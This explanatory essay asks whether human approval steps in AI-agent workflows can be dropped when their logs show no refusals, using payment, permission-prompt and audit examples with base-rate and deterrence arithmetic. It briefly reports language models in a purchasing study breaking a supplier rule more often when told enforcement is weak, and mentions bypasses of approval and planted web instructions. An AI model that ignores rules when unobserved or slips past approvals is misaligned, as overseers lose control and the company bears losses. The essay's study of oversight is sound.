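# Must a human approval step be kept if it never changes the outcome? Approvals in workflows run by AI agents

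## What is an approval step, and in what sense can it go unexercised?

An approval step is a point at which a workflow stops until a named person, the approver, allows the next action. Such steps are older than software. Many firms, for example, require a second signature before a large cheque goes out. Organisations now also use them with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, such as by running commands, editing files or preparing payments. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found that 15 included approval during operation.

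Some approval steps go months or years without a recorded refusal. They still take time, so someone eventually asks whether the organisation has to keep them. A law or contract may decide this regardless of what the step does in practice. Otherwise, the answer depends on why no refusals were recorded, which could be for several quite different reasons.

### How the step works

In an approval step, the agent proposes an action, execution pauses, a person sees a description of the action and approves or refuses it, and the system logs the decision. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents, describes the technical sequence. When the agent calls a tool that the developer has marked as sensitive, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, then passes the interruption and the saved state of the run to the developer's application. The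 application approves or rejects the action, and the same run resumes from that state. Because the application can store the state, the wait can last as long as the decision takes.

This sequence doesn't guarantee that a person takes part. OpenAI describes the decision as one for "a person or policy", and the guide's sample code prints a message that approval is required, then approves every pending action in a loop. The code is only a demonstration, but if a company copied it into a live system, the workflow would pause and then approve each action without anyone reviewing it.

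Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, another developers' guide, uses an expense claim as its example and describes both what the program does and what the approver sees. The program checks that the amount is above zero, reports that it is waiting, and pauses for up to seven days. The approver sees a card with the amount, a description, the requester's name, and two buttons, "Approve" and "Reject". If nobody responds, the software can send a reminder after four hours and pass the claim to a manager after twenty-four. A variant for sensitive operations waits for several approvers and does not count the same person twice.

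The log in Cloudflare's example has one row for each decision. Each row records the workflow's number, the decision, who made it, when, and an optional reason. The log has no field for whether the approver opened the receipt or read the description.

The decision field also accepts only "approved" and "rejected", although approvers can change the outcome in other ways. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets developers give approvers the option of editing a proposed action before it goes ahead. If an approver corrects an amount from 9,800 to 8,900 and then clicks "Approve", the outcome has changed, but a log with only those two values shows an ordinary approval. A claim that lapses because nobody answered it within seven days would not appear as a refusal either. An organisation can therefore easily mistake evidence that a step has never refused anything for evidence that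 it has never changed an outcome, which is a stronger claim.

### Where approval steps occur

The most frequent kind of approval step is the permission prompt, which asks a coding agent's user to approve a single command or tool use during a session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command, then asks whether to proceed. The developer can agree once, agree and tell the program not to ask again about commands of that form, or refuse. Some prompts also let the developer switch to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews actions in the developer's place. The approver is usually the developer who gave the agent its task, and one task can trigger dozens of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several of the company's plans would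 start in auto mode from 14 August 2026, so for many users the manual prompt is no longer the default.

Release approval comes later in software work, when a finished change is about to go live. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a setting that lets a team name up to six people or groups as reviewers, any one of whom can approve the release. Until one does, the job can't access the live system's passwords and keys. If a reviewer rejects the job, the workflow fails, as GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* explains. The team can also bar whoever started a release from approving it. This supports segregation of duties, which requires someone other than the author to approve a change so that no individual controls the process from end to end. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, describes segregation of duties as a common regulatory requirement.

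Payment approval by a second person rests on the same reasoning. One employee prepares the payment, and another checks the payee, the amount and the grounds for paying before the money leaves. When an agent prepares the payment instead, the approver is the only person who judges whether it should be made.

Approval steps also occur in decisions about individuals. An agent might rank job applicants or assess a benefit claim, and a recruiter or caseworker then confirms the result. The approver is judging a recommendation about a person, and the evidence for it may be scattered through a file. A wrong approval harms someone outside the organisation, who probably cannot see the workflow. Some of these decisions carry their own legal duties.

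### Approval before, review after, and the power to stop

People also supervise agents in other ways, and it is easy to credit an approval step with protection that comes from something else. A useful test is what happens if the person does nothing.

An approval step holds an action until a person approves it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reserves this treatment for actions that are high-risk, costly or impossible to reverse. For routine and reversible actions, such as reading a file, it proposes that the agent act and keep a log that a person can review later. If the reviewer does nothing, the action stands, and even a reviewer who finds a problem can only repair the damage. As an intermediate option, the guide proposes a notification with a short window for cancelling, thirty seconds in its example. This looks like an approval step on the screen, but the action goes ahead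 if no one responds.

The power to stop a running system applies to the whole run rather than to one request, and it depends on somebody watching or on an alarm that alerts them. Stopping the run cannot recall a payment that has already reached another bank. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group about how they oversee their agents. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that many people combine several kinds of oversight. A team that removes its permission prompts may therefore still have considerable supervision, but it may also find that nobody was doing the later review everyone had assumed was happening.

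### Never triggered, never refused, never examined

When people say "the approval never does anything", they can mean any of three things, and each calls for a different investigation. The step is *never triggered* if no case reaches it. Approval is *never refused* if cases arrive and the approver says yes to all of them. Cases are *never examined* if the approver says yes without reading them.

An approval step can go unexercised because no case reaches it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which the system first blocks whatever a "deny" rule covers, then lets through whatever an "allow" rule covers, and sends only the remainder to a human. Anthropic's coding agent has rules of this sort, plus "ask" rules that force a prompt even where an "allow" rule also applies. Each time a developer chooses not to be asked about a kind of command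 again, the program can save another "allow" rule, leaving fewer cases for human approval. Far fewer remain in auto mode, where, according to Anthropic, manual approval returns only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Cases can also bypass the step. On GitHub, administrators can by default override the protection rules and force a release through.

An empty log at such a step is not evidence of how diligent the approver is, because no requests have reached them. Anyone reviewing the step needs to find out whether the event it guards against never occurred, or occurred but bypassed the step. A rule that sends every payment above one million to the finance director may go unused for years in a small company because the company makes no payments that large, or because someone has been splitting large payments into smaller ones.

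Where cases do arrive and all of them pass, we need to know how many of the requests were bad, meaning that a careful and informed approver would have refused or changed them. If none were, a perfect approver would have produced the same log. The FCA, the British financial regulator, found this pattern in a review of more than a million technology changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Many of the firms sent major changes to a change advisory board, a committee that approves or rejects them. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year.

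The FCA took this as a reason to doubt that the boards provided assurance, and suggested that many of them may do something closer to "flight control". A board in that role would still be useful for scheduling changes, but not for filtering them. The doubt is reasonable, although the figures cannot confirm it. About 3.8% of major changes across the whole sample led to an incident, but the FCA did not publish a separate rate for the firms whose boards rejected nothing. An incident also does not prove that a careful board would have foreseen it.

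The unexamined request is the hardest of these cases to detect, because in a log like Cloudflare's it looks the same as a request that somebody read closely and approved. A reader of the log can't tell whether the approver would have stopped a bad request. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners, who could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, as the researchers point out, because few people like to report their own carelessness.

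People may approve requests without reading them carefully because of approval fatigue or automation bias. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with many similar approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this decline to the repeated clicking itself. The company has since reported that users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so fatigue may depend a lot on the form of the request. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can occur without repetition. A caseworker who sees one recommendation a week can still defer to it because a computer produced it. An organisation that tries to repair the approval step by sending fewer requests may therefore relieve fatigue without reducing automation bias.

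Some requests go unexamined even though the approver reads every word. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed, and that in 31 of those the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Prompts commonly show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the facts an approver needs may lie outside the proposed action. Sending a file to an outside address might be harmless in itself but a serious leak if the agent copied confidential data into the file ten minutes earlier. More effort from the approver would not help much in these cases, because the prompt does not show the information they need.

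### An example: 4,000 supplier payments

A hypothetical case helps distinguish these possibilities. A company uses an AI agent to prepare its 4,000 supplier payments a year. The agent reads each invoice, fills in the supplier's bank details and the amount, and pauses. A finance manager sees a card with this information and approves the payment before the money is sent. At the end of the year, the log contains 4,000 approvals and no refusals, and someone proposes removing the step.

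The step was certainly triggered, since the manager received about sixteen requests every working day. But some kinds of request may never have come up. Perhaps no supplier changed its bank account that year, in which case the log holds no evidence about how the manager would handle a fraudulent change of account. The manager certainly never used the "Reject" button. It is less clear that the manager never altered a payment, because a correction made by telephone before the click would appear in the log as a plain approval. The log also cannot show whether the manager compared the cards with the invoices or approved all sixteen requests within a minute each morning. Before dropping the step because of this record, the company would need to know how many of the 4,000 payments were wrong and whether the manager had opened any of the invoices.

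## What is the difference between explaining a step and showing that it is necessary?

Suppose the company with 4,000 supplier payments asks its finance director why a manager has to approve each one. The director answers that the company introduced the approval in 2009, after the accounts team paid both a paper invoice and a photocopy of it that the supplier had sent as a reminder. This answer could be accurate without helping the company decide whether to keep the step.

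People tend to confuse three statements about a step like this: why the company introduced it (because of double payments), what it does (the manager checks that each payment is due), and a prediction of what would happen without it (the company would make payments that it now avoids, or lose something else it needs). An old email can establish the first and a procedure manual the second, but only the prediction bears on whether the step is necessary.

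The company's past double payments no longer justify the manager's approval step. The accounting database now rejects a second invoice with the same supplier and invoice number, so a photocopied invoice never becomes a payment request. Removing the approval would not bring the double payments back. The company should still check that the database rule covers the same error. If the rule compares invoice numbers character by character, it will accept "1047" and "1047-A" as two invoices, and a manager who remembered the amount might be the only person to notice.

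The job description also needs checking, because staff asked about a step often repeat the manual. PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the American standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, requires auditors to do more than ask people about a control before concluding that it is effective.

### Control objectives and control activities

Internal-control frameworks, which companies use to organise their checks on money and records, distinguish control objectives from control activities. A control objective is the result a company wants. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, defines it as "a specific target against which to evaluate the effectiveness of controls". A control activity, which American auditors used to call a "control procedure", is what people or software do to reach that target. In the payments example, "we pay each invoice once" is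 an objective, and the manager's approval and the database rule are two activities that serve it.

With this distinction, the company can state the prediction more exactly, in terms of whether it would still meet the objective without the activity. That depends on its other activities, so an approval can be necessary in one company but not in another that makes the same payments. The PCAOB recognises that a small company may have too few accounting staff to divide duties between them, and tells the auditor to assess whether the company's alternative controls work. When a company replaces a control during the year, the auditor can generally base the opinion on the new one if it achieves the objective and has run long enough to test.

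In drug manufacturing, automation has partly replaced a human check. American manufacturing rules required a second person to check records and measurements such as container weights, yield calculations and cleaning logs. According to Chromatography Online, the rules predated extensive computerisation and were meant to catch mistakes early in the process. FDA's *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008) revised the requirements for this second-person verification. Quality Digest (2008) reported that, under the proposal that preceded the final rule, one person would be enough where automated equipment did the work, and that person would verify that the equipment was functioning accurately. The human check would still serve its original purpose.

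### Four things an approval step may do

The most obvious function of an approval step is to catch bad requests. It serves this function if the approver stops or corrects requests that nothing else would have stopped. A refusal alone does not prove that. If the bank would have returned a payment to a closed account anyway, the manager's refusal saved some administrative work but no money. An absence of refusals does not prove that the step lacks this function either.

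An approval step can also have an effect before the approver sees anything. A clerk who expects the manager to read a payment request may check it twice, and a supplier who expects the same may not try to inflate an invoice. To test for this, the company has to check whether requests arrive with fewer errors when the preparers expect a review than when they don't. Counting refusals would be misleading, because if the approval step made everyone careful, the manager would have nothing to refuse. The effect may not survive when an agent takes over the clerk's work. The people who write the agent's instructions and those who send the invoices might still take more care, but only if they believe that somebody reads the requests.

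Saying that an approval is needed for compliance explains the step but doesn't show that it is necessary. To show that, someone has to check the wording of the law, contract or other outside commitment behind it. If the wording requires a person to approve each payment, the company has to keep the step, however few problems it catches. If it requires only a result, such as adequate protection against fraud, the company may be free to choose another control activity.

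The approval may also establish who is responsible. To check whether it is needed for this, the company can ask who would answer for a wrong payment if the step were removed. If its policies already make the finance director answerable for everything the agent pays, the manager's approval adds little. If nobody would be answerable, the company could keep the step or name an owner for the agent instead. An approver also needs to be able to act on the responsibility. The PCAOB counts a control as deficient if the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence. A manager who can't open the invoices, or who would get into trouble for delaying a payment, takes the blame for errors without being able to prevent them.

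One approval can do several of these things, so showing that the manager catches no bad requests answers only part of the question. A step that passes any of the tests is *load-bearing*, meaning that removing it would change outcomes, legal standing or a claim that others rely on.

### Chesterton's fence

The best-known rule about removing things that look useless comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In "The Drift from Domesticity", a chapter of *The Thing* (1929), he imagines a reformer who wants to clear away a fence or gate across a road because he can't see the use of it. A more intelligent reformer refuses for that reason and sends him off to think, telling him that once he can come back and say what the use is, "I may allow you to destroy it."

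Chesterton argues that fences do not grow by themselves. Somebody built this one and had a reason for thinking it would do somebody good, so an observer who now finds it entirely meaningless has probably overlooked something. Chesterton was defending the family household against critics who, he thought, had never asked what it was for, but he meant the principle to cover trifles as well as great institutions. It fits approval steps well, because someone made the effort to add the manager's approval and the log of 4,000 approvals does not record why.

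Chesterton requires people to learn why a fence was put up before they remove it, but he doesn't require them to keep it. He says that a person who knows how an institution arose, and what purposes it was supposed to serve, may be able to conclude that those purposes were bad, that they have become bad, or that the institution no longer serves them. Any of these findings can justify removal. Even so, people sometimes cite the fence as a reason to leave things as they are. In Econlib's *Misusing Chesterton's Fence*, Kevin Corcoran objects to using it this way to protect economic regulations. He argues that critics who have studied why a regulation exists have already done what Chesterton asked. Corcoran reads Chesterton correctly, whether or not one shares his view of regulation.

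The rule is also incomplete because knowing why something was added doesn't make it safe to remove. In *Accidentally Load Bearing*, the blogger jefftk (2023) describes rebuilding a bathroom where a vertical stud was in the way. He could easily tell that it was part of a partition for a closet he no longer needed. But earlier alterations to the house had shifted weight onto the stud, so it was now helping to hold up the second floor, and someone who asked only why the builders had put it there would have cut it out.

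The same could happen with the manager's approval. Suppose that in 2017 the purchasing department stopped telephoning suppliers to confirm changes of bank account, because finance looked at every payment anyway. The approval, introduced to prevent double payments, then became the only check against fraudulent account changes. Nobody chose to give it that role, and the 2009 email does not mention it. The company would find out only by asking which other teams had changed their work because the approval existed.

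Other steps have no present use, and nobody remembers the reason for them. A commenter on John D. Cook's blog retells a story from Primo Levi's *The Periodic Table* about a varnish factory where Levi worked. The recipe included a raw onion, and nobody knew why. Levi discovered that workers had once used an onion to test the temperature, since it would fry if the varnish was hot enough, and that the practice had continued after it was no longer needed. *Chesterton's Fence vs The Onion in the Varnish* (Burget, 2022) sets this story against Chesterton's fence. One reader replied that the two do not conflict, because whether to investigate something and whether to remove it are separate questions. I agree with the reader, if only because nobody can tell without investigating whether a step is obsolete, like the onion, or still needed, like the closet stud.

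### When two checks cover for each other

Even a careful look at one step can mislead if another check serves the same purpose. Suppose criminals send the company ten invoices a year with altered bank details. The payment software compares every account number with the supplier register, and the manager then does the same by eye. If both checks work perfectly, the software stops all ten invoices and the manager never sees one. Removing either check for a trial year would cost the company nothing, because the other would catch all ten. Two departments could each run one of these trials and conclude that their own check was unnecessary. If both then removed their checks, the company would pay all ten invoices.

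The pattern is similar when the checks are imperfect. Suppose each check catches nine in ten bad invoices, and the two fail independently. The company then pays an average of one fraudulent invoice every ten years with both checks, one a year with either alone, and ten a year with neither. It can probably afford to lose one check, depending on the amounts, but not both. A one-year trial might not reveal the effect of removing one check, because the other has about a 35% chance of catching all ten invoices.

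These figures hold only if the two checks fail for different reasons. If the manager's screen shows a green tick from the software and the manager trusts it, a false entry in the supplier register gets past both checks, so the company is counting one check as two.

The PCAOB tells auditors that they need not test redundant controls "unless redundancy is itself a control objective". For instance, a company might want two independent checks on very large payments, in which case neither is redundant. A compensating control is a check that secures the same objective when another is missing or weak. The PCAOB says it can make up for a deficiency only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material, meaning large enough to matter to a reader of the accounts. By the same reasoning, a monthly budget review that would detect only discrepancies of £500,000 or more can't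 replace a manager who looks for a wrong payment of £24,000.

A company should therefore decide about overlapping checks together. If it removes one, it also needs to record that the other is now the only check that secures the objective. Otherwise, someone may later remove the remaining check based on an old trial.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Chesterton only requires the person who wants to remove the fence to find out what it is for. He doesn't settle who must then show whether the fence is still needed.

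There is a good case for giving that burden to whoever proposes removing the step. The time saved is visible within a week, while the harm may be rare and come years later, often to people other than those who saved the time. A year without incident is also weak evidence that the step is unnecessary. The PCAOB has auditors judge the severity of a deficiency by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect an error, whether or not one has occurred.

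But nobody can prove that an approval will never catch anything. A defender can always describe a rarer and more expensive fraud, and an organisation that accepted this argument could add approvals but never remove them. PCAOB's standard also offers some support here, because auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is. Anyone who says that the manager's approval protects the company therefore needs evidence too. Econlib's essay adds that a critic need not offer a replacement for something that does more harm than good, because doing nothing would already be an improvement. That argument is fair where an approval costs more than it saves, but it doesn't help a company whose contract requires the approval.

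A reasonable approach is for the person proposing removal to first find out why the company added the step, what depends on it now, and which outside obligations refer to it. The person who wants to keep the step should then say what function it performs and what evidence would show that it does. The evidence will often still be inconclusive, in which case the default should depend on whether the company can undo the actions being approved.

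Some rough figures show why. If each approval takes two minutes and the manager's time costs £45 an hour, 4,000 approvals cost £6,000 a year. Suppose each wrong payment loses £24,000 for good. The approvals then pay for themselves if the manager stops one wrong payment every four years, and the company could easily go several years without learning whether that happens. If the company usually recovers 90% of a wrong payment, each one costs £2,400. The manager would then have to stop five every two years to cover the cost, and the company could find out fairly quickly whether that happens.

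Once someone has done the investigation, it makes sense to remove the step on trial if the company can undo the actions it covers, because a mistake then does little harm and provides information. If the actions can't be undone, the better default is to keep the step until another control demonstrably meets the same objective.

Removing an approval may also be hard to reverse. A company can switch the step back on in an afternoon, but if the manager who knew the suppliers has left, the new approver won't have that knowledge. Restoring a step also calls for some investigation. In *Chesterton's Missing Fence*, jasoncrawford applies Chesterton's logic to reformers who want a lost fence back without knowing why someone took it down. A team that reinstates an approval after an incident should find out whether its predecessors dropped it because the approvers had stopped reading the requests.

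That possibility also limits the default for irreversible actions. If the manager approves all sixteen of the day's payments within a minute, keeping the step unchanged protects the company little more than removing it would. The company would have to fix the approval step or replace it with another control.

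## What does a record without refusals prove?

The finance manager's log of 4,000 approvals and no refusals depends on two quantities that the log doesn't contain. The base rate, *p*, is the share of payment requests that are bad. The catch rate, *s*, is the share of those bad requests that the manager stops. If the manager never refuses a good request, then every refusal is a caught bad request, and

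refusal rate = *p* × *s*

For example, if one request in 100 is bad and the manager catches half of the bad ones, the manager refuses one request in 200. (Corrections made before approval have to count as refusals here.)

A log without refusals fits equally well with a manager who received no bad requests and one who approved everything unread. A longer log wouldn't help tell these cases apart, because it would show only that refusals of bad requests are rare. To tell them apart, the company has to measure separately either how often requests are bad or how often the manager catches bad ones. It could measure the second with seeded requests, which are harmless test cases made to look bad.

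Even a log with many refusals has this problem. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Most of the remaining reviews contained only comments. Either the agents were writing better code, so that *p* fell, or the reviewers were reading it less carefully, so that *s* fell.

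Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers were reading less carefully. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines by the last tenth of their reviews, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise. But better code would give reviewers less to comment on, and agents could have improved while human programmers did not. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so the 11,429 reviews they studied can't establish whether reviewers became less careful or the code got better.

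### The rule of three

A log without refusals does put an upper limit on the product *ps*. If the requests are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *ps*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *ps* gives very nearly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who might conclude that a complication doesn't happen because they haven't seen it yet.

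With 4,000 approvals in a year and no refusals, the upper limit on the true refusal rate is 0.075%, or an average of three refusals a year. If the true rate were higher, a year without refusals would occur less than 5% of the time.

To find how many bad payments this allows, we divide by the catch rate. If the manager catches 90% of bad payments, the log is compatible with an average of up to about 3 a year. If the manager catches 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers stopped in a study by Anthropic, that rises to about 22. If the manager catches none, the log is compatible with any number. Any bad payments would have gone through, since the manager refused nothing.

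### When do the catches pay for the reviews?

Let *c* be the cost of one review and *L* the loss that the company avoids when the manager stops a bad request. An average review then saves *p* × *s* × *L*, so catching bad requests is enough to justify the step when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a review costs $2 and a bad payment loses the company $50,000. The step pays for itself if the manager catches one bad payment in every 25,000 requests. To rule out a catch rate that high with the rule of three, the company needs 3/*n* to be below 1/25,000, which takes about 75,000 clean approvals. At 4,000 payments a year, that is almost nineteen years. If a bad payment loses only $500, the manager has to catch one in 250, and the company can rule that out with about 750 clean approvals, which takes about ten weeks.

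In the $500 case, the company can conclude that the manager's current reviews cost more than they save by catching bad payments, but not that the payments are fine. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the log is consistent with 22 bad payments a year, which would lose $11,000. The reviews cost $8,000 a year, so a reviewer who caught nearly all of those payments would save more than the reviews cost. The same log could therefore be a reason to remove the step or to improve it, depending on *s*.

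In the $50,000 case, a year's log can't settle whether the step is worth its cost. It makes refusal rates above about one in 1,333 unlikely, but the step would pay for itself at any rate above one in 25,000. The one-in-1,333 limit is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the likely rate may be far lower. Using the limit as an estimate would put the savings from each $2 review at $37.50, which may be far too high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can mislead in this way when people use them in later decisions. It recommends starting from what is already known about the risk, then updating that with the data. The company could, for example, start from the wrong payments that suppliers and banks have reported to it in past years.

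*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that decision makers may mix methods when they compare options. Suppose one payment program made no errors in 4,000 payments and another made one error in the same number. The rule of three gives the first program an error rate of up to three in 4,000, while the second has an observed rate of one in 4,000. Anyone who compared these two figures would choose the second program, even though it has the worse record.

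### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent, and payments often aren't. If the 4,000 payments go to 200 suppliers, and a wrong account number in the supplier register affects every payment to that supplier, the company has closer to 200 independent cases. The limit is then 1.5% rather than 0.075%. Fraud can also come in bursts. A criminal who has broken into a supplier's email may send several false invoices in one week, and a year without fraud is weak evidence about how likely that is.

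The kinds of request in the log also matter. Perhaps only 40 of the 4,000 payments went to a new bank account. For those payments, the rule of three gives a limit of about 7.5%, even though they may be the ones that most need a check. If the agent starts paying foreign suppliers next month, the company has no record for that task.

The base rate of mistakes can change overnight when the company switches to a new version of the agent's model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant. The instructions mentioned a regulation on buying from suppliers with an environmental certificate, whose prices were nearly twice those of the others. Under identical conditions, the least compliant model chose a certified supplier 43.5% of the time and the most compliant one 89.5%, so the share of bad purchases differed more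 than fivefold. In the study, neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted how often a model would comply. After a change of model, the company should therefore start counting again from zero, at least until it has evidence that the new model makes similar mistakes.

The catch rate isn't stable either. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The rate also depends on what the approver sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which participants stopped 45% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 67.5% with a chronological log. A company that redesigns the manager's payment card has changed *s*, so its old approvals are weak evidence about the new design.

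In the same experiment, participants also turned down about 8% of the legitimate requests with the conventional prompt. A manager who made that mistake equally often would have refused over 300 of the 4,000 payments even if all of them had been good. A log without refusals is therefore a reason, though a weak one, to suspect that nobody is reading the requests. It is weak because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which probably made participants more suspicious than a manager who hardly ever sees a bad one.

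Mistaken refusals also mean that refusals in a log don't prove that the step works. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts. If all of those prompts were bad requests, and users caught 13.6% of bad requests, as the testers did, more than a fifth of all prompts would have to be bad. That is hard to believe, so either real users are much more careful than the testers were or they refuse many prompts for other reasons.

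The loss *L* is usually a guess too. It should leave out money that the company would recover and errors that another check would stop. If losses vary a lot, an average based on ordinary errors can be far too low, because one $2 million payment to a criminal would cost as much as 4,000 errors of $500. The company should also include the cost of delays and mistaken refusals in *c*.

### Refusals that nobody has to make

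So far the calculation has treated the base rate as though it would be the same without the step, which leaves out the effect on people who expect a review. Let *p*₀ be the base rate without the step and *p*₁ the base rate with it. The average saving per request is then

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* + *p*₁ × *s* × *L*

Here (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* is the saving from deterrence and extra care, and *p*₁ × *s* × *L* is the saving from catches. The log puts a limit only on the saving from catches. Suppose the company would receive ten bad requests a year without the review, each costing $5,000, and receives none with it. The manager never refuses anything, yet the review saves $50,000 a year and costs $8,000 of the manager's time.

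Game theorists study deterrence with the inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check and another player decides whether to break a rule. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains it using ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Without checks, passengers would have no financial reason to pay. If inspectors checked everybody, all passengers would pay and the inspectors would collect no fines. Fines alone are therefore a poor measure of the inspectors' value, though the city's treasurer had complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost.

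The game has an equilibrium between these extremes, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Inspectors check just often enough that a fare dodger pays as much in fines, on average, as an honest passenger does in fares. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, they check 5% of passengers. The share of passengers who dodge is just high enough for the fines to cover the cost of checking. If a check costs €1.50, that share is 2.5%. It equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, which is the same break-even condition with the fine in place of *L*.

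Avenhaus also calculates how likely detection must be to deter cheating on arms control treaties. If a cheat gains *d* when undetected and loses *b* when caught, the chance of detection must exceed *d*/(*b* + *d*). Suppose an employee could steal $10,000 with a false invoice and would lose $90,000 in future earnings if caught. On average, the employee would lose money by stealing if the chance of detection were above 10%. A manager who catches only 13.6% of bad payments could therefore deter this employee, despite missing most honest mistakes.

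A check deters people only if getting caught carries a penalty. If the manager only sends a false invoice back and asks for a new one, *b* is close to zero, and the sender may as well try again. People also have to know about the check and believe it will happen. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses inspectors who announce a strategy in advance and commit to it. A company that reviews payments without telling anyone can still catch false invoices, but it deters few people from sending them.

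### Olken's experiment on Indonesian roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested deterrence in 608 Javanese villages that were each about to build a road with public money, at an average cost of about $8,900. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly selected subdistricts, the study villages learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and would present their findings at a public village meeting.

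To measure theft, engineers dug ten core samples in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Other team members surveyed local prices and wages. Olken then compared the road's estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally goes missing without theft.

In the villages without a promised audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in the audit villages, a reduction of almost a third. The difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it was when Olken included culverts and other structures built along with the roads. One version of the analysis gave a smaller reduction of 4.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

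The timing of the audits matters most for approval steps. In most of the audit villages, the auditors came only after the engineers had finished measuring. Olken found no significant difference between these villages and the ones that auditors had also visited during construction, and concluded that the threat of an audit, rather than any correction by the auditors, had reduced the losses.

The auditors' reports showed little of this success. The auditors noted some problem in 90% of the villages, but mostly procedural faults such as missing receipts, and hardly ever evidence that could support a prosecution. The audits would have seemed useless if judged by the number of prosecutions.

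The audits had limits too. Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain of an audit. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get paid work on the audited roads. The auditors didn't examine hiring, so some officials may have switched to another way of profiting. Still, each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a smaller share of villages might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but the experiment didn't test that. It was also too short to show whether officials would learn to bribe the auditors.

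Olken also invited more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, which had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) build on the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that these efforts to involve villagers reduced missing spending only where no audit was planned. They argue that people take less part in monitoring when they can rely on an effective audit. If colleagues rely on the manager's approval in the same way, *p*₀ may fall again after the company removes the step, as they resume their own checks, so it isn't simply the base rate on the day of removal. The company can't count on that fall, though.

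### Whom can a check on an agent deter?

The officials in Olken's villages could lose their reputations and elections. Some people who work with an AI agent face similar risks. For example, an employee who configures the agent or writes its instructions could add a friend's firm to the list of approved suppliers, but would risk being fired if a manager looked into the payments.

The agent has no job to lose, and it may have no information about the review unless someone puts it in the instructions. Even then, it may not respond as an employee would. Okamoto and colleagues ordered twelve models to use certified suppliers and tested how often they complied when the instructions also mentioned a $2,400 fine that the company was unlikely to have to pay. Five models complied as often as they did without the mention of the fine, and seven complied less often. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from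 100% to 34%.

The researchers compare their result to a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The experiment shows that mentioning weak enforcement can make matters worse, and that the effect depends on the model. It doesn't show how a model would behave if it were told that a manager checks every payment, because a fine on the company isn't the same as a review of the agent's work.

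In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents played a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish one another. The agents did not punish in the same pattern as humans, and the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next. A company that hopes to make its agent more careful by telling it about the manager would have to test whether this works on its own model, and test again each time it changes the model.

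Permission prompts also deter less than payment approvals do, because the developer who answers a prompt is usually the person who gave the agent the task, and people can't do much to deter themselves. An outsider who plants malicious instructions on a web page for the agent to read might fear being caught, but probably expects to stay anonymous. Most permission prompts can therefore be justified only by the bad commands that developers actually stop.

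## How often do people catch a bad request when almost all requests are good?

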